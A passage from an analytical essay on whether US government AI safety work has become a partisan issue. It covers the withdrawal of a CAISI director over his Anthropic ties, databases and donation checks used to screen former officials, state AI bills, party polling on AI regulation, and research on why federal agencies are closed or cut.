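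In all the accounts, the government offered Burns the post and then withdrew it. They differ on whether he had properly started, who made the decision and what the motive was. Later press reports mostly follow the Post. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, for example, attributes the removal to his Anthropic ties. These reports may repeat the original story, so they add little independent support for it. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department for its specific justification and wrote only that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was the cause.

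Even so, the Post's explanation is plausible, and the department has not offered another. Burns differed from a typical candidate most obviously in having worked for Anthropic, which was in an open fight with the president. The department had presumably read his résumé before choosing him. If so, the officials who wanted a technical expert accepted his past work there, but officials closer to the president did not.

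A possible conflict of interest is also a respectable reason to hesitate over a director with Burns's background. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a director who recently worked at both might favor former colleagues or hold shares in the companies. Governments usually require officials to sell such shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. But a director who stayed out of decisions about both companies would miss much of the center's work. Neither the Post's account nor the department's statement, as reported, gives this as the reason.

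The rule against Anthropic ties seems not to have been absolute, since Paul Christiano kept a senior technical job at CAISI under Trump despite his past role in overseeing the company. But he had joined long before the Pentagon dispute, and a technical specialist attracts less attention than a director. Burns was applying for the most visible job in the office, and at a much worse time.

The administration's hostility to Anthropic was also selective. Mitchell noted reports that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model. *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reported that within a week of Burns's removal, officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation and adopt Anthropic's newest models. The government had few substitutes for a model with unusual hacking abilities, but it could replace a director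 in a day. A label may therefore exclude people even when the administration still wants what their employer makes.

Burns came to CAISI from industry and was not a Biden official trying to return, so his case shows how an employer's reputation can count against someone, but not what happens after many officials leave government. The Biden hires may have contributed indirectly by helping Anthropic become known as a Democratic company, but the fight over military use would probably have been enough on its own. A better test of the stigma claim would be a former AI Safety Institute official who joined a Democratic think tank and then applied for a job under a Republican president.

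### A database of former appointees

Excluding people by employer requires knowing where they work, and a public website called InsideBidensBasement collects that information about Biden's political appointees. The site started early in Biden's term, using ethics disclosures and links to interest groups to track who was running the government. Its staff then adapted it to follow appointees into their next jobs, according to The Daily Wire's *Database To Publicize Who Hires Biden's Appointees, After Trump Staff Were Blackballed*.

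Josh Whitehouse, who leads the project, worked in the first Trump administration's Presidential Personnel Office, which selects and vets appointees. He told The Daily Wire that the project was meant to show donors and investors which organizations had hired people from what he called "a failed administration." He considered it more important to stop Biden appointees from "burrowing", or moving into career posts where they would have legal protection and could work against the new president. The project's website also lists the aim of alerting the administration to companies that hire Biden's people in the hope of gaining influence.

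Visitors can search the site by company, which The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, described as an implicit threat. If officials can see that a company has hired many Democrats, they can treat it accordingly, and companies may decide that hiring Democrats is too risky. The article also presents the database as retaliation against Democrats who pressed companies not to hire people from Trump's first administration.

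The Revolving Door Project's tracker uses a similar method but is aimed at the next Democratic administration, while Whitehouse wants to reduce former officials' influence on a Republican one. So a former Biden official at an AI company could appear on both lists and face objections from both parties.

There is little evidence so far that Whitehouse's database has changed anyone's career. The Daily Wire doesn't name a company that turned down a candidate because of the database. The early entries the Daily Wire describes had little to do with AI safety. They included four people at Google, who worked on carbon emissions, privacy, civic outreach and compliance, and four at the law firm Covington & Burling. Because the database covers appointees, most of the AI Safety Institute's technical staff would not belong in it.

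The Daily Wire reported that a conservative group led by Tom Jones had published a "DHS Bureaucrat Watchlist" of career employees at the Department of Homeland Security. Jones believed they opposed stricter border control and would undermine Trump's policies. Such a list is more serious for experts who are supposed to serve either party, because it labels them political opponents while they are still in office. Nobody appears to have published a similar list of AI testers.

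The Daily Wire also complained that Democrats run nonprofits as "White Houses in waiting", where former officials maintain their connections until their party returns to power. This is close to the reserve claim, but made by opponents as a criticism. The article says that conservatives have nothing comparable, which overlooks the Heritage Foundation. Still, the article shows that opponents have noticed that these organizations can keep a team together, and consider this a reason to track the people inside them.

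### Donation records

Political donations are easier to check than beliefs. US campaigns don't have to name donors who give $200 or less, but the online platforms that process many small donations report every one, so a gift of a few dollars can appear in a public database with the donor's name and employer.

Reporters can also group donations by company. Mission Local used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to compare giving at Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees of both companies gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, a Democrat running for Congress in San Francisco who had written a bill to regulate AI developers. Amodei and Anthropic employees also gave to committees that supported Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written a state AI safety law. People who chose these candidates only because of AI safety would look like ordinary Democratic donors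 in the records. An Anthropic employee who gave nothing could still be labeled a Democrat because of colleagues' donations.

An administration can legally consider politics when it chooses appointees, and the Presidential Personnel Office routinely looks at their party, public statements and donations. Administrations aren't supposed to do this for career officials, but the Trump administration has created a category of about 50,000 career posts, called Schedule Policy/Career, that lack the traditional protections against political screening.

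The most detailed guide to how these checks affect AI experts is *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a post from October 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he explained that he hadn't written it but knew the author and found them reasonable. The writer is a technical specialist who consulted about seven people in policy. A shorter post, *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, makes a similar warning about very small gifts. Their claims rest on evidence of very different quality:

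| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anyone can look up donations to federal candidates | Public records |
| Administrations screen appointees for political loyalty | Established practice |
| A $25 donation to Hillary Clinton cost someone a fairly important appointee post | A second-hand story with no names |
| Donations under $10 have ruled people out of AI policy jobs | Reports from several unnamed people |
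| Donations matter little for technical career jobs | A trusted contact in the federal government |
| Giving Democrats over $10,000 makes it about 20% harder to become a career official now | The writer's own estimate |

None of the stories about lost jobs names the candidate, the post or the official who made the decision. Rejected candidates often don't learn the real reason, so some may blame a donation when the administration just preferred someone else. AI policy is also a small field, and several people who describe the same problem may have heard about a single incident. Counting their accounts as separate evidence would be another case of correlation neglect.

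The lack of named cases doesn't prove the problem is rare. People who still hope for a government job have good reason to keep quiet, and an official who illegally rejected a career candidate over a donation would be unlikely to record the reason. Informal checks are also hard to prevent. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* noted that government recruiters are not supposed to check donations, but admitted looking up other people's out of interest.

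The 20% estimate is hard to interpret because the writer doesn't define "harder." If it means a 20% lower chance of getting the job, someone with a 10% chance would drop to 8%. That is a real disadvantage but far from exclusion, and the writer thinks lacking a security clearance would hurt about as much. The writer had not heard of anyone being denied a career post because of a small donation. But people in policy told the writer that some important appointed jobs were hard to fill because the best candidates had all given to Democrats.

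The writer thinks that giving to both parties doesn't restore a neutral reputation. A past Democratic donor would probably need to give about five times as much to Republicans and have a convincing story about a change of heart. Donations to Republicans who have opposed Trump can also count against a job candidate, which suggests that the administration wants loyalty to the president as well as to the party.

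The post also includes a quiz to help technical people decide whether to stop donating to Democrats to remain eligible for jobs in a Republican administration. It subtracts two points for a donation to Clinton, Biden or Harris, one point for a public link to effective altruism or AI safety, and one point for having worked at an organization closely tied to either. The writer suspected that such links were a bigger obstacle than party affiliation at the time, and that this had also been true under Biden. If so, some experts of either party struggle to find government jobs because of these links.

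The quiz adds a point for working at least two years at a big AI company. That was reasonable advice in October 2025, but six months later Burns lost his post, reportedly because he had worked at one. Experts can avoid donating, but they can't easily predict which employer a future president will dislike.

Screening can also change behavior before anyone loses a job. The writer advises only the strongest candidates for a Republican administration to avoid giving to Democrats, and expects that one to five people may be needed for senior technical roles of this kind. If everyone who understood AI safety stopped donating, politicians who support AI safety would face well-funded opponents without their help. But if nobody held back, a Republican president would have fewer acceptable experts to choose from.

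### The Republicans who opposed Trump in 2016

Trump had excluded a group of experts before. In March 2016 more than 100 Republican foreign policy specialists signed an open letter against his candidacy, and in August 50 former senior national security officials signed another. After Trump won, his team kept most of the signers out of the administration. One exception was James Jeffrey, a former ambassador who had signed the August letter and became Trump's envoy for Syria in 2018.

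The signers had jointly and publicly stated their opinion of the candidate. The letters gave Trump's staff a ready-made list of names, so they didn't have to infer anyone's views from a job or a donor. Former officials who join the same think tank have made no such statement. A database of their employers can still list them together, but it can't show why each of them took the job.

The signers were also Republicans, so their exclusion didn't make foreign policy expertise look Democratic. It mainly harmed the individuals, and the State and Defense Departments went on with other people in charge. AI safety may be less resilient, because far fewer people can test advanced models than can run a diplomatic or military office. The government replaced Burns quickly, but three months later it needed another director.

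## Whether AI safety itself has become a party issue

The disputes over Burns, Anthropic and Moskovitz concerned particular people and organizations, and Republican voters have not rejected AI safety itself. Most want more regulation of AI, and they agree almost exactly with Democrats on some safety rules. The parties disagree more about whether to trust the government to regulate AI, and Republican politicians disagree with one another.

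### How AI bills became partisan in the states

The closest study of how AI becomes a party issue is *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The three political scientists emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed four state measures on AI through hearings and votes between 2019 and 2022. They looked for four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

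In the survey, the parties mostly agreed that AI was a problem but disagreed about what to do. About two-thirds of legislators wanted to start regulating it immediately, with no significant difference by party, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But while 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI, which is what an office like CAISI is for.

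A 2019 Idaho bill shows how the triggers work. It set rules for software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The Republican sponsor's bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem. The sponsor then narrowed the bill to letting the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

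A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, and both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Two Colorado bills offer the best comparison of AI legislation with and without expert testimony. The first, in 2021, concerned the use of AI to set insurance prices. Civil rights and consumer groups supported it, 10 insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, which won some Republican votes even though it was stricter. The academics may not be the reason, though. Only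 two witnesses opposed the second bill, and because it covered schools as well as the police, it looked less like a fight over criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that a bill's supporters choose the policy area where they expect the least partisan resistance.

The survey gives some evidence that academics can reach both parties. Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On AI policy in general, Democrats placed academics second on average and Republicans third. Both parties placed them second on ethical questions and third on security and economic competition. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that credible academics can help keep a coalition bipartisan, while advocates with party associations, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, can provoke the other side into organizing.

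Former AI officials could end up in either role, depending on where they go. The survey can't show which role they would have at a think tank, because it offered "academic researchers and think tanks" as a single choice. The British Columbia experiment on policy reports suggests that readers treat academics and think tanks quite differently.

The findings also call for caution because only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have cared more about AI than their colleagues. The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a real 15-point gap between the parties. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they missed any that failed because of partisanship. And all of this happened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, in debates about hiring, insurance and policing, not about whether an AI model could help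 build a biological weapon.

### What voters in each party think

Headlines about AI and party politics often combine three separate questions: whether people are worried about AI, whether they want more regulation, and whether they trust the government to regulate well. The parties' disagreement is least settled on the first two.

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Anderson and Bishop's Pew Research Center analysis, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell by 9 points after 2023 while Democrats' concern kept growing. The analysis also reports a party difference on regulation, but in trust rather than in support for rules. 54% of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared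 with 36% of Democrats, who trusted the European Union more than the US to do so.

Newer polls suggest that Democrats have become the more worried party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans agreed with that statement in a late-September Associated Press-NORC poll. But most people in both parties thought it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. That goal is close to the center of AI safety, and it does not yet divide the public by party.

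Majorities in both parties also want more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans held this view in October 2026. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month also found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

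Few Republicans think regulation has gone too far, despite the gap of 13 to 19 points. In the June and July survey covered by Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, almost the same as the 8% of Democrats. The parties differed because 31% of Republicans, but only 12% of Democrats, thought the government had done about the right amount. Some of those Republicans may simply approve of their own president's approach.

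Democrats and Republicans agree most closely on specific rules. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, in which 72% of each party supported testing models before release. In the same survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported requiring an off switch. An advocacy group may word its questions to draw agreement, but that would raise support in both parties and can't easily explain the small gap between them. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

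Many people's trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is in the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell among Republicans and rose by 20 points among Democrats, making Democrats the more skeptical party. If trust does depend on who is president, the parties could switch again after the next change of government, whatever the experts do in the meantime.

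| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | October 2026 | Navigator Research |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
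| Support tests before release | 72% | 72% | June 2026 | Cawley |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 54% | 70% | 2024 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |

Democrats and Republicans have also begun to differ in their confidence in AI companies. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the figure was 65% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans.

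Neither party has a consistent lead on the issue yet. In mid-September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on various issues. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected no difference, about three times the share who said the same about immigration.

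Voters also like the idea of nonpartisan experts. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, which came second, and 21% chose AI companies. Former officials who joined nonprofits could claim to be such independent experts, but those who joined OpenAI or Anthropic could not. Navigator didn't say who might pay the experts, and the answers might change if it did.

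### Conservatives against the moratorium

The clearest test of Republican politicians came in 2025, over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban, but Republicans had fought over it. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf's article for the Coefficient-funded outlet Transformer, describes the fight. Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget bill containing the ban without any Democrats, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend their states' powers, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the ban was in it.

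Ted Cruz, who had investigated effective altruist funding the year before, strongly supported the ban. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but the deal fell apart after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban. By then senators knew the ban would fail, so the final count exaggerates how strongly many of them opposed it.

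The rebellion shows that a Republican can oppose the AI industry without losing much standing in the party, but it is weaker evidence about Republican views on AI safety. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who campaigned against the ban, wanted to protect children and was happy for Texas to stay lightly regulated. The governors wanted to keep their own powers. Some evangelicals object that nothing should supersede human beings, and Joe Allen of *War Room* calls the attempt to build a superior mind blasphemous. These people might support a law on chatbots for children and have no interest in a federal office that tests models for cyber risks. They also have no particular need for the experts who ran that office under Biden.

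Alliances across party lines continued in 2026. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of AI for surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, and the leader of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, Greg Casar, sought common ground with libertarians on the same issue. In Congress, the best example is the House Science Committee's unanimous vote on CAISI. But 商傳媒 noted that Congress had still passed no bill to regulate AI by early October, despite calls for federal action from both Bernie Sanders and Bannon. Politicians can agree that AI needs rules more easily than they can settle what those rules should be. Jacobson and colleagues warned about this kind of "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak measure as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

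Conservatives who campaign on AI can still lose their standing with the White House. Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist, now chairs Humans First, which two Center for AI Safety employees incorporated. A source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group as a front for the left.

Trump's position has shifted. In September 2026, when leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump resisted because China might gain an advantage. Around the start of October, he said several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles that included independent audits, though the agreements set no penalty for breaking them. The Pentagon had attacked effective altruism by name only weeks earlier. So the administration was willing to adopt an idea from AI safety while it denounced people associated with the field.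 A voluntary agreement requires little of anyone, but this is still some evidence that AI safety can avoid being seen as partisan even when its experts are.

Republican voters haven't simply followed Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and most of the rest were unsure.

### Election money on both sides

In August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Woolf reported that in the 2026 midterm elections the committees would target politicians skeptical of AI. The $200 million is two and a half times the $80 million that the nonprofit behind Public First, the main opposing network, says it has raised.

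Public First has an arm for each party, and skepticism about AI is common in both, so neither camp can achieve its aims by helping one party alone. This should slow the usual tendency of donors to pull an issue toward one side. A Republican who supports safety rules risks attacks from the industry but can expect help from Public First. If one camp's money started going almost entirely to one party, that would be an early sign of a lasting partisan split.

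The spending may still polarize people in another way, because voters who learn about AI from campaign advertisements hear about it from candidates with party labels. More voters now have a reason to listen, since the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator.

### Other reasons the parties might divide

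The departures of 2025 are only one possible cause of a party divide over AI safety, and several others were at work earlier.

Biden, a Democrat, created the first federal AI safety office. His executive order also combined safety tests with measures against discrimination, the subject that split legislators in Illinois and Colorado. This gave Republicans a reason to object to the whole package before anyone had left government. Cruz's complaint about "woke AI 'safety' standards" in September 2024 fits this explanation well, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone noticing where former officials work.

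The parties' disagreement about the size of government also predates the AI Safety Institute. In early 2022, more than a year and a half before the institute existed, Republican state legislators were already much less willing than Democrats to expand public expertise on AI. Any proposal for a larger agency would have met some of this resistance, even if all its staff had been lifelong Republicans.

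Competition with China divides voters too. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI. A Politico poll in September, summarized in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters particularly valued keeping the lead. But competition with China may weaken Republican support for regulation more than it turns Republicans against it. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, even when told that rules might give China the advantage.

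Many safety experts want countries to cooperate on AI, and Democrats and Republicans also tend to disagree about this. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate its regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A Republican could therefore like a model test as a defense against China but dislike the same test as part of an international agreement.

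The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic extended the AI safety debate to military use, another subject that divides the parties. In the legislators' survey, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. A dispute over whether a company may restrict military uses of its models was likely to divide people by party regardless of whom the company had hired.

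Industry lobbying is harder to judge. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did, so AI companies have a more receptive audience among Republicans. Early AI developers lobbied poorly, and Jacobson and colleagues expected bipartisan bills to become rarer as the companies got better at it. The companies have become better organized since then, but they lost the fight over the moratorium. OpenAI and Anthropic also want different rules, so industry money doesn't all support the same policies.

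Cues from party leaders alone could explain the recent changes in opinion. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive in the past year. The newspaper linked the shift to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI. The survey can't prove that connection, but voters follow the president's statements far more closely than the careers of former officials.

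### How much the experts' choices matter

Given these causes, some polarization was probably coming whatever the experts did. Politicians can improvise on a new subject, but to legislate they eventually have to decide how large an agency should be, what companies must do and who pays. The parties already had positions on those questions. The timing also supports this view, since the main differences among legislators appeared years before the departures.

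Recent polls also count against the stigma claim, which predicted that Republican support would weaken. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% in early spring 2026 to 58% that summer, though the increase may be chance. The officials' career choices could hardly have changed public opinion directly, since most voters have probably never heard of any of them.

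Experts can still affect how quickly the parties divide and which side each party takes. Those sides were never obvious, since Republicans were the more worried party until about 2025. Idaho and Illinois show that bills on the same technology can produce a unanimous vote or a partisan one, depending on what their supporters ask for. Experts often help decide what to ask for. They also choose whether to describe a dangerous model as a problem of national security, consumer protection or corporate power, and whom to testify alongside.

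This reply is most convincing on narrow technical questions, such as how to test a model for hacking ability. Few legislators already have opinions on these questions, and both parties in the survey were equally willing to consult academics about specific risks. Experts have much less influence over whether Republicans want a bigger federal agency. An official who leaves for a university and advises both parties on test methods may do some good, but probably can't win Republican votes for a large regulator.

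Public opinion also doesn't fully predict the experts' prospects, because a few hundred legislators, aides and White House staff decide who gets hired and which offices survive. These people know far more than voters do about former officials and their funders. The White House reportedly rejected Burns over his connection to Anthropic two months before the survey in which 72% of Republicans supported the kind of tests he would have run.

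## Restoring a government office after it has been labelled partisan

A president who supports a closed office can reopen it within days, even if the other party objects. Its chances of surviving the next president who opposes it depend partly on whether it was restored by presidential order, through the annual budget or by law.

### What restoration requires

Executive action is the fastest way to restore an office. A president or department head can set one up using existing legal powers and money, which is how the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute. The other party doesn't have to agree, so a partisan label can't block it, but the next administration can undo it just as quickly.

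The office also needs annual funding from Congress. Spending bills need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. A small office seldom gets its own vote. Negotiators from both parties trade hundreds of items against one another, and a program that only one side values is easy to give up. A department can sometimes replace the lost money from other funds, but then the office depends on whoever runs the department.

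A statute would give the office a permanent basis in law, but it usually needs 60 Senate votes too. A partisan label does the most harm here, because a party with 53 senators would have to win over seven from the other side. The label can also stop a bill much earlier, if a hostile committee chair declines to schedule it. Reconciliation allows the Senate to pass some budget measures by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. A party could therefore use it to fund an office, but probably not to define the office's duties. And if a statute authorizes $20 million a year, Congress still has to appropriate the money.

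Even an appropriation may not restore an office if the president refuses to spend the money. In *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system*, Moynihan argued in 2025 that the White House was winning Republican votes for a budget by promising to ignore parts of it. Moynihan is a fierce critic of the administration, but he drew on CNN reporting that Republican lawmakers had far more success than Democrats in reversing cuts. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, kept open Social Security, health and weather offices in his district. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, said nobody had told him that a Social Security site in his district was to close. An office supported only by the opposition may therefore have nobody who can get its cuts reversed.

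### How often agencies close

An influential 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman undercounted how many government agencies had closed over about half a century, because its sample left out those that had both opened and closed during that time. The study found that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed, and political scientists long assumed that agencies almost never do.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected for this by following 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onward. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research, *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis gives 62%. Lewis counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of the staff and work continued elsewhere, but not if it only changed its name or moved intact to a larger body.

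Politics was one of the main causes of agency closures. In any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to close if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because a divided government is more likely to include someone who will defend the agency. The risk rose most, by 236% in Lewis's estimate, when control of both branches passed from one party to the other.

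Agencies created by statute were also about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Having a separate line in the federal budget made no measurable difference. Congress may pass statutes mainly for agencies that are already popular, so legal status may not explain the whole difference in closures. But the finding suggests that annual funding is weak protection without a statute.

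Lewis gives the example of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, an office of experts that angered members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation also opposed it. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. The bureau's published work was enough to make it a target, regardless of where its former staff had gone.

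*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) similarly found that Congress often restructures or ends individual programs, and is most likely to restructure, cut or end one when its party balance differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. This suggests that one test of a restoration is whether it wins votes from both parties. Those votes help pass the bill, and they also make a later majority less likely to see the program as its opponents' work.

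### Which agencies look liberal or conservative

Lewis inferred hostility from the party that created an agency, which is a crude measure. For example, a Republican, Richard Nixon, proposed the Environmental Protection Agency. *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, 2018) instead used a 2014 survey sent to 14,698 federal appointees and senior career managers, 24% of whom replied. More than 1,500 respondents rated agencies on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, based on leanings that lasted under presidents of both parties because of law, practice, culture or tradition.

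Executives didn't all use the scale in the same way, so everyone also rated the same two central agencies, which gave the researchers a common reference point. They gave more weight to people who had worked with the agency in question. Their method produced scores for 165 agencies, with an average of zero. Negative scores mean that executives saw the agency as liberal:

| Agency | Perceived leaning |
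|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | −1.59 |
| National Institutes of Health | −1.22 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | −1.08 |
| National Science Foundation | −0.69 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | −0.48 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 0.01 |
| National Security Staff (White House) | 0.03 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 1.55 |
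| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 1.66 |

Executives saw NIST, CAISI's parent, as almost exactly midway between liberal and conservative, which is unusual for a federal science agency. They saw the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which studies the climate and belongs to the same department, as clearly liberal. So scientific work alone doesn't give an agency a party label.

The NIST score is imprecise, though, because only 25 executives rated the agency. The plausible range runs from −0.40 to 0.49. A score near zero can also mean that few people know what an agency does. Richardson and colleagues found that agencies with many "don't know" answers tended to score near the center. Obscurity may have protected NIST as much as a reputation for balance did. The AI Safety Institute drew far more attention from politicians than most of NIST's measurement work, and an office's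 reputation can differ from that of its parent agency. In the State Department, for example, executives saw the bureau that guards diplomats as much more conservative than the one that deals with democracy and human rights.

The scores correlate closely with those of outside experts (0.88), fairly closely with the average politics of each agency's career executives (0.75), and much less with employees' political donations (0.48). Donations are a rough guide to a whole workforce's politics, but the gap suggests that executives were judging more than which party employees donated to.

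### The layoffs of 2025

These scores predicted which agencies the Trump administration would cut. In February 2025 Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, compared them with the first layoffs by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* repeated the analysis with slightly newer data on 118 agencies. In that analysis, an agency one point closer to the liberal end of the scale was about 21 percentage points more likely to have had layoffs, after accounting for budget and staff size. Bonica had estimated 23 points.

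By the newer estimate, the National Institutes of Health was about 26 percentage points more likely to face layoffs than an agency of the same size with NIST's neutral score. But the three factors together explained only 27% of the variation between agencies. Bonica recorded only whether an agency had any forced layoffs, so a loss of ten people counted the same as a loss of a thousand.

Another weakness is the survey's age. By 2025 nobody could repeat it fairly, because executives already knew which agencies had suffered. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, avoided this problem by using three language models released before the layoffs began. Wu gave each model every pair of agencies from a set of 123 and asked which one people perceived as more liberal. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with the 2014 survey. They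 also predicted the layoffs, using layoff data that Wu had updated to May 12, 2025.

Wu then scored agencies on whether people saw them as producing or spreading knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Education Department scored highest. Agencies with high scores were more likely to have layoffs, even compared with others of the same perceived ideology. No independent survey exists to check this second measure against, and Wu does not claim that either perception caused the cuts. But the finding is a warning for CAISI, because an office can avoid looking liberal and still attract hostility for being full of experts.

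Karen Baehler, a public administration scholar at American University, reports that 322,000 people left the federal government in 2025, only 24,000 of them involuntarily. Staff numbers fell by 92% at USAID, 51% at the White House Council on Environmental Quality and 1% at the Department of Homeland Security. These differences fit Bonica's pattern, though the administration also had policy reasons to spare Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law.

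*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found no evidence that departures differed by party, although job satisfaction and engagement fell sharply among Democrats and independents and much less among Republicans. The administration seems to have cut agencies according to their reputations, and employees of all parties left.

This evidence counts against the stigma claim, the view that officials create a partisan label by moving together to opposition-aligned organizations. The executives gave their ratings in 2014, so what officials did after leaving in 2025 could not have affected them. For most agencies, the label seems to come from the mission. But averages over more than a hundred agencies can hide exceptions, and small expert offices may depend more on the reputations of a few people. Three cases show how this can happen.

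### The White House pandemic directorate

President Barack Obama's staff created the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It was a small team on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy. Its first head, Beth Cameron, was a biologist who had worked on biological threats at the State and Defense Departments.

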